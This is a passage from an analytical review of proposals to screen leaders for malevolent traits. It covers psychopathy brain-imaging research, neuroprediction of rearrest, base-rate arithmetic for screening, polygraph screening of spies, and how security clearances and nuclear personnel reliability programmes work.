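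In *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in 39 German men with scores of 20 or more. Higher Factor 2 scores went with smaller volumes in many brain regions, but no link with Factor 1 remained significant after correction for the number of regions tested. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real link. But when studies find differences in opposite directions, giving a typical effect size makes little sense.

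Reviews have often made research on brain structure in psychopathy look more consistent than it is. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava et al., 2021) compared 38 original studies with 45 reviews. Of the 791 results in the original studies, 64% were null (not statistically significant), compared with only 9% of the 1,001 results in the reviews. For the amygdala, six of 13 original results were null, but only three of the 116 in reviews were. Reviews that recommended using the findings in criminal justice were no more accurate than the rest.

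Small studies often miss small effects, so a null result does not prove that there is no difference. If the brains did not differ, only about 5% of properly run tests would be positive by chance, but 36% were. Some of the excess could be because researchers and journals favour positive results. Some differences probably exist, but they look too small and inconsistent for screening. Harris left structural scans off the list of promising methods, expecting that few people flagged by a scan alone would have the traits.

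### Differences in brain activity

Functional MRI's record is no better. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 functional and 24 structural studies of an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that several theories link to psychopathy. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4% showed no significant effect, and the significant differences in activity were widely scattered. Studies with more participants found null results only slightly less often. Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed about whether the upper part of this area is more or less active in psychopathy.

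Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen worked on both this review and the one on coding bias, so the two are not independent. All three are critics of the PCL-R. But Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs, who worked on the 2024 review, had published one of the earlier meta-analyses with positive findings.

Functional MRI, like many laboratory tests of attention and self-control, is also less reliable for individuals than for groups. A reanalysis led by the neuroscientist Ahmad Hariri found that it is good at identifying the brain areas a task engages across a group, but that conclusions about an individual are highly suspect (Duke Today, 2020). In the team's meta-analysis of people scanned more than once, the average reliability was about 0.4.

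### Scalp voltage, pupils and blinking

A single EEG response is tiny, so researchers show someone many faces and average the recordings. Studies have found weaker responses to fearful faces in people high in "meanness", the callous side of psychopathy. Research on a related brain response suggests the likely size of this difference. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Yu Gao and Adrian Raine found that this related response, which peaks about 300 milliseconds after a notable sound or image, was about 0.25 standard deviations smaller in antisocial people than in others. A difference of that size gives an AUC of only 0.57.

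Pupil measurements are cheap and quick, but the results depend on who takes part. Daniel Burley, Nicola Gray and Robert Snowden reported in 2017 that psychopathic traits were unrelated to pupil responses among 102 members of the public, who saw emotional scenes and faces and heard emotional sounds. They later found that the pupils of male offenders high in psychopathy widened less at unpleasant images. If that contrast is real, the test works best on offenders, whom a criminal record would already identify.

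In the startle test, sensors near the eye record how hard someone blinks at a sudden noise. Most people blink harder while looking at something unpleasant, such as a gun pointed at them. In 1993 Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang studied 54 imprisoned sexual offenders and found that this increase was missing in the most psychopathic of them. Later research has linked the weaker reflex to boldness in particular. This is a problem for screening because a rescue worker can be fearless without being cruel. Published effects for both pupil and startle tests vary too much between groups and methods to give one typical figure.

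Experience can also dull people's reactions. In 2007 Yawei Cheng and colleagues showed videos of needles entering skin to doctors who practised acupuncture and to other people. The doctors had much weaker responses in brain areas associated with pain. A test for indifference to suffering might therefore flag surgeons and paramedics.

### Predicting rearrest from a scan

*Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to predict conduct from brain activity, though it concerned crime in general, not malevolence. The researchers scanned 96 men before their release from two New Mexico prisons. During the scan, the men saw a series of letters, 84% of them X and 16% K, each shown for a quarter of a second. They had to press a button as quickly as possible for every X but not for a K. On average, they wrongly pressed it for a quarter of the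 Ks.

The researchers measured how strongly these mistakes activated the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people notice errors and control impulses. They had picked the exact spot beforehand using scans of 102 non-offenders, so they could not choose the spot that best fitted the rearrest data. They then tracked the men for up to four years, and almost three years on average. The odds of rearrest were about twice as high for men with low activity as for men with high activity, after adjustment for age, PCL-R scores, drug and alcohol problems, and mistakes on the task.

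Factor 1 scores did not predict rearrest, and police rearrested only nine of the men for violent crimes. The scan therefore seems to have picked up poor impulse control more than callousness. A strategically malevolent person has good self-control by definition and would probably pass it.

Aharoni and colleagues wrote that even a replicated result would not show that scans are suitable for judging individuals. They also doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk tools.

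In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2013) pointed out that the study had not tested its predictions on anyone new. A statistical model usually fits the people it was built on better than it fits others, because it also fits their chance quirks. Aharoni and colleagues had published their data, so Poldrack could check how much this mattered. He repeatedly divided the men into ten groups, built the model on nine and tested it on the tenth.

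Poldrack scored the forecasts with the Brier score, based on the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving everyone a 50% chance scores 0.25. A model without brain data scored 0.214, and adding brain activity improved this to 0.207. Poldrack concluded that the scans contained relevant information but that the gain was "exceedingly small". Aharoni's team later published a further analysis with more favourable accuracy figures. Poldrack replied that the team still had not tested the model on people outside the sample.

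The scan would help little with decisions about individuals. Police rearrested 60% of the men in the lower half for brain activity and 46% of those in the upper half, or roughly 29 and 22 men out of 48 each. A test that flagged the whole lower half would have caught 29 of the 51 men who were rearrested (a sensitivity of 57%) and cleared 26 of the 45 who were not (a specificity of 58%), compared with about 50% on both measures for a coin toss.

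### Later tests by Kiehl's group

Kent Kiehl, one of the researchers behind the 2013 study, has continued this work at the Mind Research Network in New Mexico, which takes a mobile scanner to prisons. In *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (2015), Steele, Claus and colleagues added EEG recordings for 45 of the original 96 men. According to *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026), the combination of scans and EEG was 78% accurate, compared with 65% to 75% for current risk tools. But this gain was measured in 45 men from the original sample and could easily shrink in a new group.

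In *Age of gray matters*, Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues (2018) used brain scans of 1,332 male prisoners to build a model that estimates a person's age. In a much smaller sample of 93 other offenders, predictions of reoffending were more accurate when they used the estimated age of certain brain regions instead of actual age.

*The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (Allen, 2021), a doctoral dissertation whose collaborators included Aharoni and Kiehl, put the 2013 finding to a much tougher test. It used the same task and a brain region chosen in advance to study 290 men and 248 women outside the original sample. Over four years, brain activity did not improve predictions of any type of rearrest in the men. Women with higher activity were more likely to be rearrested for non-violent offenses, the opposite of the 2013 finding. Adding the scan raised the AUC for the women from 0.681 to 0.695.

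Allen describes the results as modest support for the method, partly because weak links appeared over longer periods, including with violent rearrest in men. That seems generous, because the result for women was barely significant (*p* = 0.046) on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in only one direction. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double that figure, putting it above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) later published a paper on the women, *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*. Allen also cites a separate study of 127 men that found no link between rearrest and error-related activity in this region on its own.

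### Machine learning and new people

*Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* (2020) expected AI predictions of reoffending from brain data to become available soon. Machine learning can combine thousands of measurements from a scan, which makes testing on new people even more important. With 100 people and 360 measurements of each, a computer can usually find a formula that reproduces everyone's psychopathy score exactly, even if the measurements are random noise and the formula is useless for anyone else.

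Recent studies that did test new people have had limited success, even with ordinary personality traits. *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome* (2025) used maps of the brain's wiring from 426 people to predict five broad traits, and the predictions were weak and unstable. In *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions* (2026), researchers first tried 12 models for predicting neuroticism from functional MRI, and none worked. They then tried 252 models on a wider set of outcomes. The best one predicted vulnerability to stress with a correlation of 0.21 in the original sample and 0.19 in new people. The result held up well, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people in vulnerability to stress.

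Radecki and colleagues found that brain structure helped predict Factor 1 psychopathy scores in prisoners whose data had not been used to train the model. This is more relevant to screening than most earlier findings because Factor 1 covers callousness and manipulation. However, the model was both trained and tested on prisoners, and Kiehl's organisation had recruited and scanned all of them.

### Why prisoners are a poor training sample

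A predictor trained on data from prisoners may detect things that are common in prison, such as impulsiveness, drug use or head injuries, and wrongly clear a malevolent person who has none of these.

Evidence from people outside prison suggests that this is a real danger. In 2005 Yaling Yang, Adrian Raine and colleagues compared psychopathic people who had criminal convictions with others who had escaped conviction. The convicted group had about 22% less prefrontal grey matter than a control group, while the unconvicted group showed no significant reduction. *Common and distinct morphometric correlates of the Dark Triad traits* reports that well-functioning adults with higher Factor 1 scores tended to have a larger amygdala, the opposite of what theories based on offenders predict.

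White-collar criminals also differ from the usual picture of a thin or shrunken prefrontal cortex. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (2026) includes a study by Raine and colleagues of 21 white-collar criminals and 21 people matched for other kinds of crime. The white-collar criminals had a thicker cortex in several areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex. All of these studies are small, and white-collar crime is not the same as malevolence. But a test for a thin or shrunken prefrontal cortex might well miss the people advocates of screening most want to catch.

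Althaus and Baumann recognise this bias and say that researchers would need to correct for it. To do so, they would first have to identify a sample of successful malevolent people. Any brain-based test also depends on the questionnaires, interviews or records that researchers used to label its training examples. A scan may be hard to fake, but if a malevolent person has deceived the assessors, their scan will be labelled harmless and the test will be trained on that error.

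### How someone could beat the measurements

Structural MRI is the hardest of these measures to fake because people can't change the size of their amygdala at will. They can still ruin the scan by moving. Radecki and colleagues excluded 105 of 912 men because their scans failed quality control, and those men had volunteered and had no obvious reason to sabotage the scan.

Functional MRI is easier to disrupt. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested an experimental fMRI lie detector that correctly classified every participant. Its accuracy fell to 33% when participants learned to make tiny, hidden finger and toe movements at certain moments. The test was designed to detect lies, not callousness, but a test of reactions to suffering would depend on similar comparisons between moments in a scan.

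People may be able to mislead a brain scan by changing what they think about. Harma Meffert and colleagues reported in 2013 that psychopathic offenders had weaker brain responses than other men to films of hands hurting or caressing each other. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. A callous candidate who knew what the test was for might be able to make the same effort for an hour, then stop making it once in office.

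The cheaper measures can also be distorted. People can look at a dull corner of a distressing picture or widen their pupils by doing mental arithmetic. Sedatives can weaken the startle response, so a person with normal reactions who took one for anxiety might look psychopathic. Harris ruled out measures such as heart rate and sweating, partly because people can change their arousal by hyperventilating. An assessor could use an eye tracker to catch people who look away, and could repeat a spoiled test or treat persistent movement as a refusal. But the assessor would have no comparable way to check that someone is thinking about the picture.

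### Judging a brain instead of conduct

A candidate who has never mistreated anyone could lose a post because of how their brain reacts to a photograph. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that it may be unfair to judge people by a scan instead of their behaviour, especially if they cannot change what it measures. They reply that employers already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence. They also compare such tests to top-secret clearances, for which people accept intrusive checks because so much is at stake. Aharoni and colleagues add that brain activity may be easier to change than some risk factors already in use, such as age at first offence.

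Harris gives the example of pilots, who often have to undergo an EEG to look for signs of epilepsy. But a seizure in a cockpit is dangerous whatever the pilot intends, whereas a person who feels little for others can still decide to obey the law. Also, no known brain pattern is linked to the abuse of power nearly as strongly as epilepsy is linked to seizures. High stakes can justify an intrusive test only if it is accurate. This objection would be weaker if an unusual scan only led investigators to look more closely at someone's record, because the final decision would then rest on conduct.

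## Base rates, false alarms and missed cases

When a trait is rare, a test that is right about nine people in ten can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because a small error rate among the many people without the trait can produce more false alarms than there are people with it. The *base rate* is the share of the tested group that has the trait, and the *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have it.

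### The same test at different base rates

Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 candidates, and 1% of them have strongly malevolent traits. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 8 of the 10 malevolent candidates and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99 people. Only 8 of the 107 flagged people have the traits, so the positive predictive value is 7.5%.

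The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the table shows. Fractions of a person are averages over many such groups.

| Base rate | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |

These figures follow from Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, the formula is:

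positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

At a base rate of 1%, better sensitivity hardly raises the positive predictive value, which would still be only 9.2% for a test that caught all 10 malevolent candidates. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% would lift the positive predictive value to 45% by cutting the false alarms from 99 to about 10.

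Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. An organisation that cleared all 1,000 candidates without testing them would judge 990 correctly, compared with 899 if it used the test. But this comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and advocates of screening think that admitting a malevolent leader is far worse than turning away a harmless one.

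Repeated screening of politicians, which the 2024 forum post suggested, adds false alarms. If one flag were enough to end a career and the tests' errors were unrelated, three tests would exclude 27% of harmless politicians.

### Adding another test

An organisation could instead require a second test to confirm the first. Suppose the base rate is 1%, everyone flagged takes a second test with the same accuracy, and the two tests make unrelated errors. The second test flags 6.4 of the 8 malevolent candidates and 9.9 of the 99 harmless ones. The positive predictive value rises from 7.5% to 39%, but the organisation misses 3.6 malevolent candidates instead of 2. If it gave everyone both tests and excluded anyone flagged by either, it would catch 9.6 of the 10 malevolent candidates but also exclude 188 harmless people.

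Combining tests helps much less when they share errors. A charming candidate may fool both an interviewer and former colleagues, and a blunt but kind one may make a bad impression on them all. Suppose the second test flags half of the 99 harmless people the first test flagged, and 90% of the 8 malevolent ones. Its sensitivity and specificity across all 1,000 candidates could still be 80% and 90%. But it would confirm 7.2 correct flags and 49.5 false ones, for a positive predictive value of only 13%. Combining a questionnaire with a brain-scan model trained on similar questionnaires might have the same problem.

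### What modest differences mean for individuals

A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% are optimistic figures. Studies often report how far apart two groups' average scores are, in standard deviations, a measure known as *d*. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives a formula that links this gap to the AUC. Rearranged, it is:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

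Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average. The formula assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. A difference of one standard deviation between the groups' averages, which psychologists consider large, gives an AUC of Φ(0.71), or about 0.76.

To clear 90% of harmless people, the organisation must set the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations above their average score. If malevolent people score one standard deviation higher on average, the cut-off is still 0.28 standard deviations above the malevolent group's average, so the test flags only about 39% of them. The table gives the results for other differences between the two averages, with specificity fixed at 90%.

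| Difference in standard deviations | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 96% | 8.8% |

The test in the earlier example would need a difference of about 2.1 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.93. That AUC is far above the PCL-R's usual AUCs for predicting aggression in institutions, although predicting aggression is a different task from recognising a trait.

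A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more malevolent candidates. With a difference of one standard deviation and a specificity of 99%, the test would wrongly flag only about 10 of the 990 harmless candidates, but it would catch just one of the 10 malevolent ones.

Low base rates also make correlations look small. By Salgado's formulas, a difference of one standard deviation corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 when half the group has the trait, 0.29 when a tenth has it, and 0.10 when 1% has it. So the PCL-R's defenders have a point that a small correlation with a rare outcome is not trivial. But this does not help an employer much, because the test still produces the same false alarms.

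### How common psychopathy is

Most research on base rates concerns psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples with a total of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The average was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments. An increase in the base rate from 1.2% to 5.4% would raise the example test's positive predictive value from 9% to 31%.

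Some of this variation comes from the definitions. Several studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above a norm group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, that cutoff counts about 2.3% of the norm group, even if everyone in it is harmless. Other studies sorted people into statistical clusters and counted everyone in the most psychopathic one. Estimates also varied by type of sample, averaging 1.9% in community samples and 8.1% among university students. When the analysis included both the type of sample and the instrument, the effect of the instrument narrowly missed statistical significance.

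A newer Spanish study suggests a lower figure. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the personality scores of 682 people. Under most of these, a person had clinical psychopathy if at least 75% of the relevant traits were one standard deviation or more from the average in the psychopathic direction. About 0.55% of the sample met the definitions of clinical psychopathy, and 1.65% met looser ones. But 0.55% is only about four people. The participants also rated themselves, and psychology students recruited them from among their own relatives and friends.

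Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 289 people recruited to represent US adults. The scores followed a bell curve, which fits the view that any cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Criminal behaviour was associated with boldness and poor self-restraint but not with meanness, the part of psychopathy closest to malevolence.

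*Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026) cites a finding by Jeremy Coid and Min Yang that people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of Great Britain's population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. This is a good reason to want to find them, but at a base rate of 0.7%, the example test would wrongly flag about 18 people for each one it caught.

A positive result on such a test is much more likely to be correct in prisons, where psychopathy is more common. In the PCL-R's North American norms, 15.7% of male prisoners score 30 or more. If the example test were equally accurate in both groups, 60% of the prisoners it flagged would have psychopathy, compared with 9% of people flagged in a general population with a base rate of 1.2%. An instrument's success in prison is therefore weak evidence of how often it would be right about parliamentary candidates.

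### How little is known about people in power

The base rate could be much higher among leaders than among the public, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell how useful screening would be. Sanz-García and colleagues found an average rate of 12.9% in organisations, based on only three studies with 668 people in total, including Babiak's study of managers. None of the three sampled heads of government or founders of AI companies.

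The political scientist Brian Klaas writes in *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, published in The Garden of Forking Paths, that psychopaths are between four and 100 times as common among leaders as in the general population, depending on the study, and that some of the best studies put the figure closer to 25. If 1.2% of the public has psychopathy, multiples of four, 25 and 100 imply rates among leaders of 4.8%, 30% and an impossible 120%. The example test's positive predictive value would be 29% at a rate of 4.8% and 77% at a rate of 30%, so an organisation could not know whether most of its flags were right.

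Self-report surveys do not settle how common malevolent traits are among leaders. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014), in *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, surveyed 3,388 people online and found that psychopathic traits were moderately associated with holding leadership and management positions. The link was mainly with fearless dominance, a combination of social influence, fearlessness and resistance to stress that a kind leader could also have.

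*Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?* (Maier, Dian and Oschatz, 2022) analysed answers from 1,632 candidates in German state elections. The candidates averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale of dark traits, about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had scored on related but different questionnaires. One of the six statements was "I want my rivals to fail", which most candidates could honestly agree with. Fewer than half of the invited candidates took part, and sitting members of parliament were less likely to take part than others. Candidates with higher scores were no more likely to win.

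Schumacher and Zettler's *House of Cards or West Wing?* found that 239 candidates for the Danish parliament reported much higher Honesty-Humility than ordinary citizens. The candidates may be more honest and modest, or they may be more practised at presenting themselves that way. In either case, average scores do not show how many candidates are extreme. Researchers know even less about how common sadism is among leaders, and nobody has a base rate for strategic malevolence.

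### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Governments have faced the same base-rate problem when screening for spies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the Department of Energy should use polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying.

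The council imagined using a polygraph test with an AUC of 0.90 to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It considered this accuracy higher than the evidence gave reason to expect. The table shows the results at two cut-offs.

| Result | Cut-off set to catch most spies | Cut-off set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
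| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive cut-off, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. At the stricter one, most of the spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. Clearing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for the department to rely on in screening. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually staged crimes. Screening uses vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, so its accuracy is almost certainly lower. Trained spies might also learn to beat the test. The department later narrowed its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of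 Energy*.

If agencies used polygraphs at all, the council wanted a failed test to lead only to a detailed investigation, not to a decision about someone's job. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually check a positive result with a more accurate test. The council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several screening methods but found no serious studies of doing so.

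Polygraphs may still be useful if people believe in them, because employees may confess and would-be spies may not apply. Tests for malevolence would probably benefit less from such belief. Fear of detection can persuade someone not to sell secrets. It might also discourage some callous people from seeking a post, but it cannot make them care about others.

### When exclusion costs less than admission

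The right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is malevolent, given everything the organisation knows, including the test result. Let *C* be the cost of excluding a harmless candidate, and *L* the loss from admitting a malevolent one. Excluding the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and admitting them has an expected cost of *pL*. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

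*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If wrongly admitting someone does nine times as much harm as wrongly excluding someone, the organisation should exclude anyone with more than a 10% probability of being malevolent. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%. In the original example, a flagged candidate has a 7.5% probability of being malevolent, so excluding them is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 12 times *C*.

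Enormous stakes may justify many false alarms. A permanent dictatorship, Althaus and Baumann's worst case, could easily do more harm than turning away 99 harmless candidates, even counting the lasting damage that a label like "malevolent" can do to them.

The argument for screening is strongest when there are many good candidates for a few posts. Suppose the organisation fills 10 posts at random from the 1,000 candidates. Without the test, it would appoint 0.1 malevolent people on average. Choosing only from the 893 who passed would lower the average to 0.02. The 99 false alarms would also do less harm than they seem to, because only about one of those people would otherwise have got a post.

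### Where the argument from high stakes breaks down

Taken literally, the rule can recommend excluding everyone. In the example, 2 of the 893 people who pass are malevolent, or about 0.2%. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is 0.1%, so the rule would exclude them too. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer discussed a similar problem in medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A test is worth giving only if its result could change what the doctor does. The example test meets that condition only if *L* is between about 12 and 446 times *C*. Below that range, the rule recommends admitting everyone, and above it, the rule recommends admitting nobody.

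The rule also leaves out fairness. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 7.9% of men and 2.9% of women had psychopathy, although the later Spanish study found no significant difference between the sexes. An organisation that accepted the 2021 figures and used a 5% threshold could bar every man and admit every woman without testing anyone.

Because someone has to fill the post, the organisation should compare the candidate with their likely replacement. If the replacement has a probability *q* of being malevolent, exclusion is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Replacing a flagged candidate with someone who passed the same test is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 13 times *C*. If the replacement has a 5% chance of being malevolent, *L* must be more than 37 times *C*. Exclusion is never worthwhile if the replacement is at least as likely to be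 malevolent as the candidate.

In politics, whoever replaces a rejected candidate could quite plausibly be a risk. The runner-up in a fierce competition that favours ruthless people may be no kinder than the winner, and may have passed the screening test only by being better at faking a good result. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders chosen at random would be as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, which may be better than choosing them through such a competition.

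Passing a test can also create false confidence. The National Research Council warned that too much faith in polygraphs could lead agencies to relax other security measures. With a difference of one standard deviation, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%, someone who passes still has a 0.7% chance of being malevolent. If a board then supervised its chief executive less closely, and this let a malevolent one do twice as much harm, the expected harm would be about 36% higher than with no test.

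The biggest difficulty is that *L* is guesswork. It depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and on how much a malevolent person in the post would raise its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as wrongly excluding one candidate. If a malevolent leader raises its probability by one in 10,000, *L* is 100 times *C*, and the organisation should exclude anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being malevolent. If the increase is one in a million, *L* equals *C*, and the threshold is 50%. Althaus and Baumann's evidence is not enough to tell which of these two cases is closer to the truth. The estimate would also differ for a junior engineer, a minister with many checks on their power and a founder with none.

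## Security clearances and personnel reliability programmes

Security clearances are the closest thing governments have to mass screening for trustworthiness, and Althaus and Baumann cite them as a precedent for intrusive checks on leaders. Personnel reliability programmes go further by continually checking people who handle nuclear weapons, nuclear material or dangerous pathogens. Neither was designed to find malevolent traits, and both depend mostly on people's records and on what others notice about them.

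### From questionnaire to decision

Applicants for a US top-secret clearance start by filling in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which the government has been preparing to replace since 2023. It covers homes and jobs over the past ten years, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. It also asks whether a health professional has ever diagnosed the applicant with certain conditions, including antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps with psychopathy. However, strategically malevolent people rarely have a diagnosis.

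Investigators compare the applicant's answers with police, court, credit, employment and education records. They interview the applicant, then people who know the applicant, including some the applicant did not suggest. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph or a psychological assessment, but an ordinary top-secret clearance requires neither.

An official called an adjudicator then decides, using 13 guidelines that apply across the executive branch. The Director of National Intelligence issues these *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* as Security Executive Agent. They have been in force since June 2017 and cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

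Adjudicators must weigh all reliable information about a person, good and bad, under what the guidelines call the "whole-person concept". Relevant factors include how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again. Suppose an employer dismissed someone at 23 for falsifying expenses, and that person is now 38 with an otherwise clean record. If they disclose the dismissal, the adjudicator can treat the misconduct as old and unlikely to recur, but if they leave it out and an investigator finds it, the recent lie may count for more than the old fraud. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to be honest about anything investigators can check, but a strategically malevolent person with a clean record could pass by telling the truth.

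Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in principle sets a very low threshold for exclusion. But there is some doubt about everyone, and the guidelines allow exceptions. For example, an agency can clear someone on condition that they accept extra monitoring or attend counselling. It also cannot act against anyone solely because a polygraph examiner thinks they lied.

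### What the guidelines say about character

Four of the guidelines come closest to the traits that advocates of screening worry about.

| Guideline | What can count against someone |
|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Lying to investigators, a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking, disruptive or violent behaviour |
| Psychological conditions | Manipulative, exploitative, deceitful, impulsive or violent behaviour that may indicate a mental or personality condition |
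| Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a charge or conviction |
| Financial considerations | Embezzlement, fraud and other deceptive practices |

None of the 13 US adjudicative guidelines for security clearances covers cruelty as such. They mention child or spouse abuse only as an example of an alcohol-related incident, though an adjudicator could also treat it as a crime. Someone who enjoys humiliating subordinates but breaks no rules might raise no concern.

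The guideline on psychological conditions comes closest to a check for malevolent traits. It does not require a diagnosis, and it directs adjudicators to consult a mental health professional accepted by the government. Adjudicators may not hold counselling alone against anyone. The guideline's weakness is that someone must first notice the behaviour and report it.

The guidelines do not cover the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or other federal judges whom the President appoints. The President, the kind of leader Althaus and Baumann most want to screen, therefore gets access to classified information without going through this process.

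### Appeals, continuous vetting and backlogs

Someone who is denied a clearance or loses one generally receives written reasons and can reply, hire a lawyer and appeal to a panel. Employees of government contractors can usually have a hearing before an administrative judge. Courts rarely reconsider the decision itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive branch should predict who can be trusted with secrets. Their reluctance also makes it hard to challenge a revocation made for political reasons.

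For decades, investigators re-examined people with top-secret clearances about every five years, so a problem could go unnoticed for a long time. Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial and other databases throughout a person's career and alert officials to events such as an arrest. The Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared staff in 2021. Continuous vetting catches such events sooner than periodic reviews did, but the databases don't measure traits such as callousness.

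Thorough checks are also slow. The backlog of background investigations peaked at about 725,000 cases in 2018, fell to roughly 200,000 by 2020 and climbed back to nearly 300,000 by late 2024, when a top-secret clearance took around eight months on average. Screening a few hundred powerful people would not strain such a system much, but adding a psychological assessment for every clearance holder would.

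### Nuclear weapons, material and power plants

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program dates from the early 1960s and covers military staff who work with nuclear weapons. A certifying official, usually the person's commander, interviews them and reviews their security, medical and work records. Supervisors and colleagues are then expected to watch for changes in one another daily and report them. The commander can suspend someone at once and later remove them permanently.

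The political scientist Scott Sagan reported that the programme used to remove between 2.5% and 5% of its certified staff each year, for reasons including drug abuse, alcohol abuse and negligence. These figures, mostly from the Cold War, show that commanders were willing to remove people, but not how many of those people would have done harm. Certified staff can also be dishonest. In 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests, or in knowing about the cheating and not reporting it.

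The rules for civilian nuclear weapons workers are more detailed. Under the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), anyone with access to nuclear explosives, or to the most sensitive quantities of weapons-usable material, needs a clearance and a separate certificate that lasts no more than a year. To renew it, they have to pass four reviews:

- a supervisor's review of their conduct
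- a medical assessment, which includes an interview with a psychologist
- a management evaluation, which includes random drug and alcohol tests
- a check of their security file

Workers also take a psychological test at the start and every third year, meant to detect tendencies that would cause problems with reliability and judgement. Supervisors look for signs such as deceit, hostility towards colleagues, uncontrolled anger and recurring financial trouble. Certified workers must report such behaviour in themselves and each other.

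A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must stop the worker's nuclear work immediately, cut off their access to the material and notify management within 24 hours. Temporary removal is only a precaution and is not in itself a reason to stop the worker's pay. If a senior manager later revokes the worker's certificate, the worker has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. At a hearing, the worker must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify a new certificate. The judge will not consider evidence that the worker has reformed since the decision, and must resolve any doubt against them.

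Such strict rules are easier to defend when people who lose the certificate can continue their careers. Workers the department removes can often do another job, but a politician barred from office has no equivalent post.

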